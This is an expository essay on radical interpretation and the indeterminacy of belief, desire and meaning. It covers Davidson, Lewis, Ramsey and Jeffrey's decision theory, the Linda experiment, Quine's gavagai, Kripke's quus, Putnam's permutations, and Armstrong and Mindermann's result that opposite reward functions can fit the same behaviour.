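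Davidson answers the objection that truth conditions are too weak to give meanings by having the interpreter test her whole theory of a language, rather than her reading of one sentence at a time. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is correct that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, but this is useless as an interpretation. An interpreter who reads "Schnee" as "grass" and "weiss" as "green" gets that sentence's truth value right. But she gets "Das ist Schnee" wrong, because people accept it in front of snow and reject it in front of grass.

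### Charity and the handsome yawl

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires the interpreter to attribute beliefs to a speaker that are consistent with one another, and correspondence requires that his beliefs about the world around him be mostly true in her view. She needs both because a set of beliefs can be consistent and entirely false.

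Davidson imagines two people watching a ketch sail past. One says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the shorter one stands. The speaker may be using "yawl" in the familiar sense and have a false belief about the mast's position, or he may have a true belief about the boat and use "yawl" for what his companion calls a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, charity favours the second reading as more plausible.

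In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) gives some rough priorities. Agreement about general laws usually matters more than agreement about particular cases, and agreement about what anyone can observe matters more than agreement about what is hidden or inferred. He admits that he can't make these rules precise. He also came to think that "charity" was the wrong word, since it suggests that the interpreter is being kind. In his view she has no alternative, because if she finds a speaker wrong about nearly everything, she has no reason to think she has understood him.

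McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, rejects this. He argues that if correct interpretation guaranteed that people's beliefs were mostly true, the traditional doubts about the external world and other minds would not arise, which he finds absurd. Davidson accepts this consequence but concludes that general scepticism makes no sense. So McGinn's argument will persuade only those who already take scepticism seriously.

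Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, proposes translating people so that they come out with beliefs and practices we can explain, rather than beliefs we agree with. Early in an investigation, this rule and charity lead to the same translations, but later they can lead to different ones. For example, a medieval farmer who says that the sun goes round the earth is making an easily explained error, and an interpreter who changed the meaning of "sun" to make him right would have misunderstood him.

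### Lewis's problem about Karl

Lewis (1974) took the title *Radical Interpretation* from Davidson but posed a larger problem. He imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his movements, the light and sound that reach him, the state of every particle in him, his whole history, and how all this would differ in other circumstances. From these facts alone, she has to work out what Karl believes and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean.

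Lewis uses his all-knowing interpreter to ask how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind. He isn't describing an investigation that anyone could carry out. He assumes that the physical facts do determine the mental ones, to the extent that anything does, so two Karls who were physically alike in every way could not differ in what they believe, desire or mean.

The link between the two sets of facts comes from common sense. Lewis thinks we all share a theory of persons, made up of platitudes about how beliefs, desires, perception and action normally go together, and that something counts as a belief or a desire only if it more or less fits this theory. Scientific findings that go beyond common sense have to stay out, because they would change the subject. He extracts six principles:

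1. Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in our opinion, given the life he has had.
2. Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they make it a good thing for his arm to go up then.
3. Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to try to say only what is true in their language, and rely on one another to do so.
4. Generativity: a finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of Karl's sentences.
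5. Manifestation: what Karl is disposed to say normally shows what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive people or keep a secret.
6. Triangle: Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis's version of charity allows for Karl's having had different evidence, rather than simply maximising agreement. Lewis asks whether a single way of learning from experience would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. If Karl has seen hundreds of swans, all white, and has never heard of a black one, this principle favours crediting him with the false belief that all swans are white. Lewis treats desires in a similar way. One set of basic values should yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. The match is only approximate, since Karl's upbringing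 may have taught him to like raw eel.

The principle of truthfulness connects these attitudes to words. Lewis gives Karl a sentence of Pig Latin, "Ionlay!" For it to mean that a lion is present, Karl must want not to say it unless there is a lion, believe that the people he talks to want the same, and come to believe there is a lion when he hears them say it.

Lewis disagrees with Davidson about where to start. As he reconstructs Davidson's method, the interpreter settles Karl's beliefs and meanings from the sentences he accepts, and only then uses his actions to find out what he wants. Lewis thinks this wastes evidence, because people also show what they believe by what they do. He would first work out all of Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour and history, treating speech as just more behaviour, and then work out what Karl's words mean. Ruth's reaching for the umbrella would then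 count as evidence from the start. If the problem can't be solved in stages, Lewis would let the interpreter try every complete solution and see which ones fit.

Lewis counts the path of Karl's fingers as behaviour, but not his signing a cheque, because that description already attributes an intention to him. Although Lewis takes the state of every particle in Karl's brain as given, his six principles use only Karl's movements, his dispositions to speak, and his history of evidence and training. They could not distinguish two Karls who matched in these respects and differed only in how their brains were wired.

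When the principles conflict, different compromises between them may be equally good. Lewis accepts this indeterminacy, but he does not accept that two different sets of beliefs, desires and truth conditions could both fit all the constraints perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that he had left out a constraint. He later proposed an additional one, a preference for contents that pick out natural kinds of thing. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he admitted that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic" way, as if Karl were the only creature of his kind.

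### Preferences between sentences that nobody has yet interpreted

By 1980 Davidson also wanted the theory to include desire from the start. An interpreter can't tell that Kurt holds a sentence true without assuming a good deal about what he is trying to do, since he may be nodding out of politeness. Holding a sentence true is also all-or-nothing, while evidence makes people more or less confident. To find out what a speaker means by "There has been a burglary", it helps to know how much more confident he becomes in it when he accepts "The window is broken".

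Decision theory deals with degrees. It represents a rational person as having a number for how likely she thinks each thing is and a number for how much she wants it, and as choosing the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. An observer sees only the choices, which depend on both numbers. Frank Ramsey found a way to separate them in the 1920s. Suppose that Ruth doesn't mind which of these two bets she gets:

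| | If it rains | If it doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $1,000 | a kick |
| Second bet | a kick | $1,000 |

Let *p* be Ruth's probability for rain, *a* the value to her of $1,000 and *b* the value to her of a kick. If the bets are equally good, then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*, which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*a* − *b*) = 0. She prefers money to kicks, so *a* and *b* differ, and *p* must be 1/2. An observer who has found one event to which she gives probability 1/2 can use it in further bets to measure her other values, and then use those values to measure her other probabilities.

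Ramsey's method works only if Ruth understands the bets as the observer does. Davidson's interpreter can't assume this, because the interpreter doesn't know which sentences describe bets. Davidson therefore takes as evidence which of two sentences a speaker would prefer to be true, when the interpreter doesn't know what either sentence means. To get numbers from these preferences, he adapts Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which doesn't use bets.

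Jeffrey gives each proposition a desirability, which is roughly how welcome its truth would be. If two propositions can't both be true, the desirability of "one or the other" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. Davidson applies the rule to sentences. For a sentence *s* and its negation, the two probabilities add up to 1, so:

des(*s* or not-*s*) = prob(*s*) × des(*s*) + prob(not-*s*) × des(not-*s*)

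"*s* or not-*s*" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens. Nobody has a reason to welcome or regret it, so Jeffrey sets its desirability at 0. Suppose that *s* has desirability 3 for Ruth and not-*s* has −1. If *p* is the probability she gives *s*, the weighted average 3*p* − (1 − *p*) must equal 0, so *p* = 1/4. If she thought *s* as likely as not, the average would be 1, and she would have to welcome a tautology. If not-*s* had desirability −3 instead, *p* would be 1/2. An interpreter can therefore learn something about Ruth's beliefs from her preferences alone, before understanding *s*.

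The figure of 1/4 depends on the scale, since, as Davidson notes, Jeffrey's method fixes the numbers less tightly than Ramsey's. If we replace every desirability *d* by *d*/(1 + 0.1*d*), 3 becomes about 2.31 and −1 becomes about −1.11. As long as every desirability was above −10, the order of Ruth's preferences stays the same, but the probability of *s* rises to 0.325. Davidson accepts this looseness because he expects something similar in the interpretation of language, where he compares it to weighing things in grams or in ounces. That comparison doesn't suit Jeffrey's numbers very well, because changing them in this way can alter which of two sentences Ruth thinks more likely, while changing from grams to ounces never alters which of two parcels is heavier.

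The calculation also requires the interpreter to recognise the negation of *s* before she knows any words of the language. Davidson solves this with a connective that logicians write as a stroke, where *s*|*t* means that *s* and *t* are not both true. The other connectives of elementary logic can be defined from it. For example, *s*|*s* means "not *s*". By Jeffrey's rule, a sentence and its negation can't both rank above a tautology, or both below it. The interpreter takes an unknown word that joins pairs of sentences, supposes that it is the stroke, and checks whether the speaker's preferences fit this pattern. Davidson argues that if they fit it for all sentences, and the speaker isn't indifferent between all the compounds, the word can only mean "not both".

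Once the interpreter has identified one logical word, she finds the others and works out the probability and desirability of every sentence. She then identifies the words for "all", "some" and "is the same as" from patterns in what the speaker accepts. Next she looks at what changes the speaker's confidence in a sentence. If it rises whenever the coffee is ready and falls when it isn't, she tentatively takes the sentence to mean that the coffee is ready. For words further from observation, she looks at which sentences the speaker treats as evidence for which others.

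Davidson wants to show that belief, desire and meaning could all be worked out together from one simpler attitude, though he doesn't claim that anyone learns a language this way. The simpler attitude is still psychological, and an experimenter would need some way to detect it. Davidson thinks we could tell if the method of detection was wrong, because the results would make no sense.

### Davidson's own experiments

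Lepore and Ludwig trace Davidson's project in the theory of meaning partly to work he began at Stanford in the 1950s. There he and the philosopher Patrick Suppes joined Sidney Siegel in decision theory experiments to test whether people choose as Ramsey's theory requires. They needed an event that people would think exactly as likely as not, so they used a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. They used nonsense syllables so that nobody's fondness for heads or for a lucky number would affect the choices.

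In a later experiment with Merrill Carlsmith, Davidson offered people every possible pair from a small set of options, and repeated the series over several sessions. The options were complicated enough that nobody could remember earlier choices, and nobody received any winnings until the end. He looked for cycles, in which someone chose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. The cycles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent. Being asked had changed people's answers, so a theory of fixed preferences could not predict them. But when Davidson took the option each person picked most often from a pair as their real preference, he found almost no cycles over the whole experiment. He could not find a theory to explain this, and gave up experimental psychology.

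Given a fixed behavioural test for "prefers", decision theory was a strong empirical claim, and such results showed it to be false. But one could equally assume that the theory was true and conclude that the test was a poor guide to what people prefer. Davidson thought that an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran in Jerusalem could also be read either way. Almost everyone preferred a certain $400 to an even chance of $1,000, and almost everyone preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 to a one-in-five chance of $400. If winning nothing has value 0, the first preference implies that $400 is worth more than half as much as $1,000, and the second implies that it is worth less than half. Tversky pointed out that this is a contradiction only if money is all that counts. Winning nothing may feel worse to someone who has turned down a certain $400, and the choices are consistent if that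 disappointment is given a separate value.

Davidson concluded that we have no clear idea what would show decision theory to be false. He compared the theory to the measurement of length. If one rod seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would blame the measurements, because we don't know what "longer" would mean otherwise. Similarly, he thought we can make sense of attributing preferences to someone only against a background of coherent attitudes.

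This makes it very easy to excuse apparent inconsistency. Piper's *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* describes a man called Cyril who chooses F over G, then G over H, then H over F. An interpreter can always avoid calling him inconsistent by saying that he changed his mind before the third choice. Davidson's defence is that particular attributions can still fail. When we explain that President Ford compromised on an energy bill to please the voters, we commit ourselves to expectations about what else Ford will do, and hardly any about people in general. Later behaviour can count against the claim about Ford, but it doesn't test the assumption that he is rational. Similarly, saying that Cyril changed his mind implies that he will now choose H over F again, so the excuse becomes less plausible if he keeps repeating the cycle.

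Suppes's *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* questions Davidson's further contrast between psychology and physics. The discovery that asking people questions alters their preferences doesn't set psychology apart, because measuring a system in quantum mechanics also disturbs it.

### Linda the bank teller

People's choices are harder to redescribe in an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

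An interpreter following the principle of charity will suspect a misunderstanding, because these students use "and" correctly in other situations. In everyday English "probable" can mean something like "plausible", and the story about the feminist bank teller is more plausible. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer defended this reply in 1999. The students may also have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, because it appeared next to the longer option.

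If either suggestion is right, the error should go away when the wording changes. Tversky and Kahneman tried changing the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% of 75 people still ranked the feminist bank teller option higher. When they dropped the word "probable" and asked people which statement they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% of 60 people picked the feminist bank teller option. In 1988, Klaus Fiedler reduced the error much more, from 91% of people to 22%, by asking how many of 100 people who fit the description are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

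Misunderstanding therefore explains some of the original result, but probably not all of it. The bets removed one ambiguity and left the other, but in 2002 Ashley Sides and colleagues combined bets with statements worded to rule out the "not a feminist" reading, and found the error as often as when they asked about probability. The bets matter especially for Davidson's theory because they replace a question about a word with a preference. Both bets pay the same, and the longer statement can't come true without the shorter one, so a person who prefers the longer bet has made a mistake, whatever she means by "probable".

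The experimenters needed charity to identify this mistake, because they had to take the students to be reasonable about nearly everything else. They assumed that the students had understood the description, knew what a bank teller was, and wanted the $10.

### Eleven cents change

Stephen Stich raised a more general objection to Dennett in 1981. The intentional stance starts by assuming perfect rationality, yet we easily describe people's bad reasoning in terms of beliefs. Dennett could insist that people are perfectly rational and explain away the experiments that suggest otherwise. Or he could relax the standard of rationality for each new failing, but then it would no longer be clear what the standard was.

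Stich and Dennett disagreed about a boy who runs a lemonade stand. His sign gives the price as 12 cents, a customer hands him a quarter, and he gives back 11 cents instead of 13. Stich regards this as an ordinary mistake that a theory of belief should allow for. In a reply published the same year, Dennett asked which belief the mistake consists in. The boy might think that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he has handed over 13. But if the customer points out the error, he will probably blush, apologise and hand over two more cents, which suggests that he had the right beliefs about coins and subtraction. Dennett thinks there may be no list of beliefs that fits what the boy did at that moment. To explain it, we have to leave the intentional stance and look for a lapse in how his mind works.

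Stich thought that we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves, mistakes included, rather than with an ideal reasoner. We easily understand the boy who gives the wrong change because we have made the same mistake. Dennett replied that the two methods are hard to separate, since our only guide to how people ought to reason is how we ourselves reason when we are careful.

Stich is right that we are often more confident that someone has made a mistake than Dennett's account would lead us to expect. But the boy's behaviour supports Dennett on another point. Although it clearly shows that something went wrong, and a few more questions would rule out a false belief about subtraction, it may never identify a particular false belief as the cause of the error.

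### Where unreason can show

Davidson once walked into a neighbour's house thinking it was his own. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought it was exceptionally kind of her to do so in his house. He supposed his wife had moved the furniture and bought some more. He says it was irrational to keep inventing strange explanations when, by his own standards, he should have considered a simpler one. The belief that he was at home wasn't irrational in itself, and he recognised no evidence against it at the time.

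He generalises from this case that no single belief is irrational on its own, however odd it looks. Someone who is sure that his lottery ticket will win may have inside information. We call him irrational because we assume that he has none, knows the odds, and accepts that his confidence should match them. Irrationality is then a conflict among a person's own attitudes, and an observer can find it by establishing each of them separately. Someone who stays up arguing about politics, while sincerely saying that he enjoys none of it and will change nobody's mind, is acting against his own judgement. A man may also believe that he is bald and believe that he is not, if he keeps the two beliefs apart. But Davidson holds that nothing the man could say or do would be good enough evidence that he believes, with full understanding, that he is both bald and not bald. An interpreter who attributed that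 belief to him would have misunderstood him.

Davidson also considers someone who rejects the standards themselves. He imagines a person looking for a house to rent. She prefers a large one at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, and the medium one to a small one at $600, because each time she thinks the extra space is worth the extra rent. But she prefers the small house to the large one, because the difference in rent between those two is too great. When she is told that these preferences are inconsistent, she replies that consistency is Davidson's standard and not hers. If all three are available, she will take the large one. Davidson admits that it is hard to show her why she is wrong. He concludes that it was a mistake to ask her to accept the principle of consistency, because anyone who has preferences already conforms to it most of the time.

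For the same reason, he denies that it is an empirical question whether a creature with beliefs is generally rational. Suppose Ruth says it is about to rain, agrees that when it rains it pours, and denies that it is about to pour. She says she wants to stay dry but leaves her umbrella in the stand, though she has no reason to leave it. If this happens once, we can say that she believes it will rain and is being unreasonable. If everything she says and does is like this, we no longer have grounds for saying that she believes it will rain, wants to stay dry, or means rain by "rain". Global irrationality would be like Dennett's image F, in which half the dots are wrong and there are no bars left for the errors to interrupt. An observer of such behaviour might conclude that a system has no beliefs, but not that it has beliefs and is unreasonable in all of them.

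Errors that follow a rule need not make a person hard to interpret. A gambler who always expects black after five reds is wrong by Davidson's standards, but he is easy to interpret and predict. Davidson does not list the principles that a believer must mostly obey, and he says that nobody can settle in advance how far a person could stray from them and still be intelligible.

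## Can behaviour single out one correct attribution?

Davidson's interpreter can reject any reading that makes a speaker wrong or unreasonable about nearly everything, but more than one reading may remain. This alone shows only that the evidence underdetermines the choice between them. If nobody offers Ruth the raincoat, an observer can't tell whether she expects rain or is returning something she borrowed. There is still a fact to find out, because she would have responded to the offer differently in the two cases.

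Indeterminacy is the claim that no fact settles which attribution is correct. To argue for it, a philosopher has to give the observer ideally everything that a person does and would do, and then construct two attributions that both fit. Haukioja (2017) names Quine's, Kripke's and Putnam's as three central arguments about indeterminate reference in analytic philosophy. These all start from words, while more recent arguments start from choices and extend indeterminacy to desires, where it is harder to accept.

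### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". She guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether he assents or dissents.

This method excludes many translations. If the man assents when he sees a brown rabbit and dissents when he sees a white cat, "gavagai" doesn't mean "white thing". But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. He would assent and dissent on the same occasions whichever of the three "gavagai" meant. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one.

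The linguist could point to an ear and then to a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the man says yes, he seems to mean whole rabbits, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But she has assumed that one of his words means "the same as". If it means "part of the same animal as", his answer fits rabbit parts too. Gareth Evans suggested looking at how people combine words. If someone sees a brown rabbit with a white foot and rejects "white gavagai", they are apparently not talking about parts, because one of the parts is white. The linguist can again keep the rabbit-part translation, by translating "white" as "part of a white animal". Such changes make her manual clumsier, but nothing the man does rules them out.

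Quine concluded that there is nothing further for the linguist to discover. His example supports this only for single words. The word "gavagai" applies to different things under the rival translations, but the sentence "Gavagai" is true in the same situations under all of them. Quine also believed that two translation manuals could fit all the evidence and still give a whole sentence different overall meanings, but his example doesn't show this.

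### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's example, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, needs no foreign language. Suppose that Ruth has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that when she said "plus" in the past, she meant a different function, quus, for which *Meaning and Rule-Following* gives Kripke's definition:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

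If she meant quus, the answer that agrees with her past meaning is 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both hypotheses. She may remember learning to add by putting two heaps together and counting the result, but the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant a procedure that gives 5 when either heap has 57 or more things in it. Boghossian, in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), finds it indisputable that neither past use nor a speaker's experiences can make a word mean one thing rather than another. Kripke's claim that dispositions can't do this either is the controversial step.

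The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists finitude and systematic error among the problems for the view that Ruth's dispositions fix what she means. The view does rule out quus as first defined, because she would have said 125 if someone had asked her yesterday. But some numbers are so long that nobody could read them out in a lifetime, so Ruth has no disposition to add them. If the sceptic moves the break in quus from 57 to one of those numbers, the new function fits everything she would ever say. The problem of error arises if Ruth regularly forgets to carry a digit in long sums. If she means whatever function her answers follow, those answers are correct by her own standard and she never makes a mistake.

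A defender of a dispositional account can appeal to what Ruth would say if she lived long enough, had enough memory and made no mistakes. Kripke replies that we have no idea what she would say under those conditions, and that we can't identify her mistakes without already knowing which function she means. He also rejects the argument that she means plus because that hypothesis is simpler. Simplicity may help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic is asking what the fact is. Many philosophers have since defended dispositional accounts against these objections.

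Looking for the meaning in Ruth's thoughts instead of her words doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes Boghossian's observation that the sceptic's argument uses only features of content, so it applies to anything that has content. If Ruth had a symbol for addition in her brain, we could still ask whether that symbol stood for plus or quus.

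### Cats and cherries

Hilary Putnam described a scheme that changes what every word refers to at once. In the version that PhilPapers summarises, "cat" applies to things that might be cherries. This could work by pairing each cat with a different cherry. "Tibbles" then refers to the cherry paired with Tibbles, "cat" applies to every cherry paired with a cat, and "is asleep" applies to a cherry when the cat paired with it is asleep. Every other word changes in the same way. "Tibbles is asleep" is still true exactly when Tibbles is asleep, though it is now about a cherry. Every other sentence also keeps its truth conditions, so a speaker's assent and dissent can't distinguish the new scheme from the old one.

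Putnam used the argument against a form of realism on which even an ideal theory of the world could be false. He didn't accept that "cat" might refer to cherries. One objection is that cats, not cherries, cause us to say "cat". Putnam answered that the causal theory of reference is just more theory, and that we can reinterpret the word "cause" along with all the others. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, objects that if causation fixes reference, a correct interpretation has to link words to the things that really cause their use, and not just make the sentence "causation fixes reference" come out true.

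### Opposite desires and the same behaviour

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, applies this kind of argument directly to belief and desire, developing a sketch by Lewis. Karl sees some banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw, and hits the near end so that they fly up and he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he thinks the world works normally and wants to be rich in such a world. The rival explanation is that he thinks things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and wants to be rich in a world like that. On this explanation, he also thinks a normal world is vanishingly unlikely and doesn't care what would happen to him in one. Hitting the seesaw makes sense on both explanations.

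Williams constructs a rival attribution by swapping normal and abnormal worlds throughout Karl's beliefs and desires. The rival fits everything Karl would choose given his evidence. This result depends on how one defines rational choice. Lewis's original argument fails on the definition Lewis accepted, though Williams offers ways to extend the argument.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use much simpler mathematics to show that opposite desires can fit the same behaviour. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer estimates what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives a number for how good each action is in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into actions and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer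 already knows what the person would do in every situation and has to work out *p* and *R*.

Suppose Ruth takes the umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. Here are two reward functions for her:

| Situation | Action | *R* | −*R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Take umbrella | 1 | −1 |
| Rain | Leave umbrella | −1 | 1 |
| Dry | Take umbrella | −1 | 1 |
| Dry | Leave umbrella | 1 | −1 |

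A rational planner chooses the action with the highest reward. Given *R*, it takes the umbrella in the rain and leaves it on dry days. An anti-rational planner chooses the action with the lowest reward, so given −*R* it does the same. Ruth may therefore want to stay dry and be good at it, or she may want to get wet and always choose the action that serves that goal worst.

The trick works for any planner. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), since the two changes of sign cancel. Offering Ruth a raincoat or asking what she wants only adds rows to the table. Answering is also an action, so if she wants to get wet but her planner gets everything backwards, she will say that she wants to stay dry.

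In a poker example from the same paper, further behaviour does help. Alice calls with a very strong hand that only one possible hand of Bob's could beat. She may want the money and have worked out that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. An observer who assumes that Alice acts sensibly on her desires could test which explanation is right by showing her Bob's cards and seeing what she does. The test fails if he allows that she may act against her desires.

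### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When two theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces them, much as Dennett measured patterns in rows of dots. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes very little code, so the sensible description of Ruth and its opposite are about equally simple.

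Some useless descriptions are simpler than the sensible one. In one, the planner lists what Ruth does regardless of reward, and the reward is 0 for everything, so she wants nothing. In another, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever Ruth does and 0 for anything else. Writing either program takes only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. No program that fits her behaviour could be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward produces that behaviour in full.

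A sensible description has to contain more. If Ruth sometimes gets wet because she left her umbrella at home, it has to record that she forgot it and didn't want to get wet. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such judgements add a great deal of information to a record of what people do. As evidence, they point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that one person may change her mind about which choice was rational. Their comparisons of length also assume a reasonable programming language, since anyone could design one with a very short name for the sensible description. Opposite descriptions match exactly in behaviour whether or not the conjecture and this assumption hold.

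Dennett's answer to the lectern example also rules out the reward function on which Ruth wants to do whatever she does, because that function adds nothing to a list of her actions. But his tests of prediction and compression can't rule out the opposite description, which predicts her behaviour as well as the sensible one and is about as short. He excludes that description at the first step of his strategy, by assuming that she is rational.

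Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption of this kind "normative", meaning that it concerns what counts as a reasonable planner or a likely reward, and that observation alone can't supply it. With a strong enough assumption, experiments become informative again. They cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that if people always choose optimally, an observer who watches them in a wide enough range of environments can recover their rewards up to a change of scale. A weaker assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This fits some data well, but when someone keeps making the same mistake, it leads the observer to take the mistake for a preference. Another method starts from this assumption and adjusts the planner to fit the person's biases, or learns the planner from cases where the observer already knows the rewards.

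"Normative" may be too strong a word for some of these assumptions. It could simply be a fact about Ruth that she usually acts in ways that get her what she wants, even if nobody can establish this from her behaviour alone.

Behaviour could distinguish some of the rivals discussed so far, if the observer makes the ordinary assumptions about everything else:

| Rival attributions | Behaviour that would distinguish them |
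|---|---|
| Ruth expects rain, or is returning a loan | Her response to the offer of a raincoat |
| Alice wants money, or wants Bob to win | What she does when she knows his cards |
| "Plus" means plus, or quus with a break at 57 | Her answer to 68 + 57 |
| "Plus" means plus, or quus with a break beyond any number she could add | None |
| "Gavagai" means rabbit, or undetached rabbit part | None, if the linguist adjusts other words |
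| "Cat" refers to cats, or to cherries | None, if every other word changes too |
| Karl believes in a normal world, or in a bubble | None, on the theories of choice for which the argument works |
| Ruth wants to stay dry and is rational, or wants to get wet and is anti-rational | None |

The last five pairs are indeterminate only if nothing but behaviour decides between them. In a 2015 interview for the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Williams described several ways to respond to such cases. His first instinct was to look for a missing constraint that excludes the strange interpretations. Another is to accept that content is less determinate than we thought and ask what we would lose by doing so.

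### Naturalness

Lewis thought Putnam's conclusion was plainly false, so he was sure that some constraint was missing. He illustrated the problem with a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The name can refer to someone because the other words in the detective's description already refer to things. If every word had to get its reference the same way, the only remaining requirement would be that our statements come out true. Lewis pointed out that almost any world with enough things in it can satisfy almost any consistent theory under some interpretation.

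Lewis's solution is that some things are better candidates for reference than others. Cats have a real similarity to one another, while most definable classes are arbitrary collections. The difference is one of degree, so even a poor candidate can be referred to, as Lewis shows by describing an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. A correct interpretation strikes the best balance between choosing natural referents and making what people say true. Lewis expects some vagueness about how to strike this balance, and accepts the moderate indeterminacy that results.

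This excludes the cherries and gives us a reason to prefer plus to quus. It is much less useful for "gavagai", since Lewis admits that undetached rabbit parts seem hardly less natural than rabbits. It also doesn't help us work out what Ruth wants, because being dry is no more natural than being wet.

### Good reasons

Williams thinks the missing constraint is substantive rationality. Structural rationality requires having consistent beliefs and taking the means to one's ends. Substantive rationality also requires responding to reasons, for example by believing what the evidence supports. Pautz, reviewing Williams's book, explains the difference with the example of Sally, who ducks when an enemy throws a rock at her. One possible interpretation is that she believes the rock is flying away from her, wants it to hit her, and thinks ducking will magically make it turn round. These attitudes are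 coherent and explain why she ducked. But she can see the rock coming and has good reason not to want to be hit, so on Williams's view this interpretation is wrong. The same standard counts against the bubble, because Karl has no evidence that the world changes a few hundred miles away.

Williams also uses this standard to explain why naturalness matters. People form general beliefs to explain what they observe, and arbitrary properties make bad explanations. If we took Sally's word "red" to stand for an arbitrary property, we would be treating her as a worse reasoner than she is. Imogen Dickie objected with a case in which a demon hits balls with a racquet so that the red ones happen to turn upwards. Redness doesn't explain why those balls turn upwards, so it seems no better a candidate for what "red" stands for than an arbitrary property. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, answers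 that Sally would still be justified in believing that red balls turn upwards, because this best explains what she has seen.

Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, questions whether Williams needs substantive rationality. If Sally's perceptions already represent ordinary spatial relations and her thoughts take their content from her perceptions, the bubble interpretation is wrong from the start. Williams replies that the content of perception faces the same problem. Suppose a perceptual state has the function of responding when one thing is to the left of another. Whenever one thing is to the left of another, their partners, paired as the cats and cherries were, stand in a corresponding "permuted" relation. The state therefore also responds whenever the permuted relation holds, and its function may not favour one relation over the other.

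Substantive rationality could settle what Ruth wants, but only if she has reason to want to stay dry. As Pautz notes, Williams says much less about reasons for desires than about reasons for beliefs. Pautz suggests that experience could supply reasons for desires, since feeling pain may give a person a reason to want it to stop. Without such an account, the interpreter has no basis for preferring *R* to −*R*.

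### Living with indeterminacy

Quine, Davidson and Dennett thought we could accept some indeterminacy without losing anything important. This is plausible for the cats and cherries, because the new scheme doesn't make anyone's beliefs false or change what people do. Davidson's comparison with grams and ounces fits this case well, since the two schemes record the same facts in different ways. It fits Dennett's observers, Jones and Brown, less well, because their accounts of Ella sometimes lead to different predictions.

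It is much harder to accept that no fact decides whether Ruth wants to stay dry or get wet. A friend who wants to help her has to know whether to hand her the umbrella or hide it. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about unreliable information to show that, whatever the friend does, some reward function consistent with Ruth's behaviour would make that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

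### Filling the gap with a norm

Kripke also objected that even if Ruth's dispositions matched addition perfectly, they would show only that she will say 125, not that she would be justified in saying it. Some philosophers conclude that to say what she means by "plus" is partly to say how she ought to use it. Brandom develops this idea through the commitments that speakers undertake, and Gibbard through plans for what to accept.

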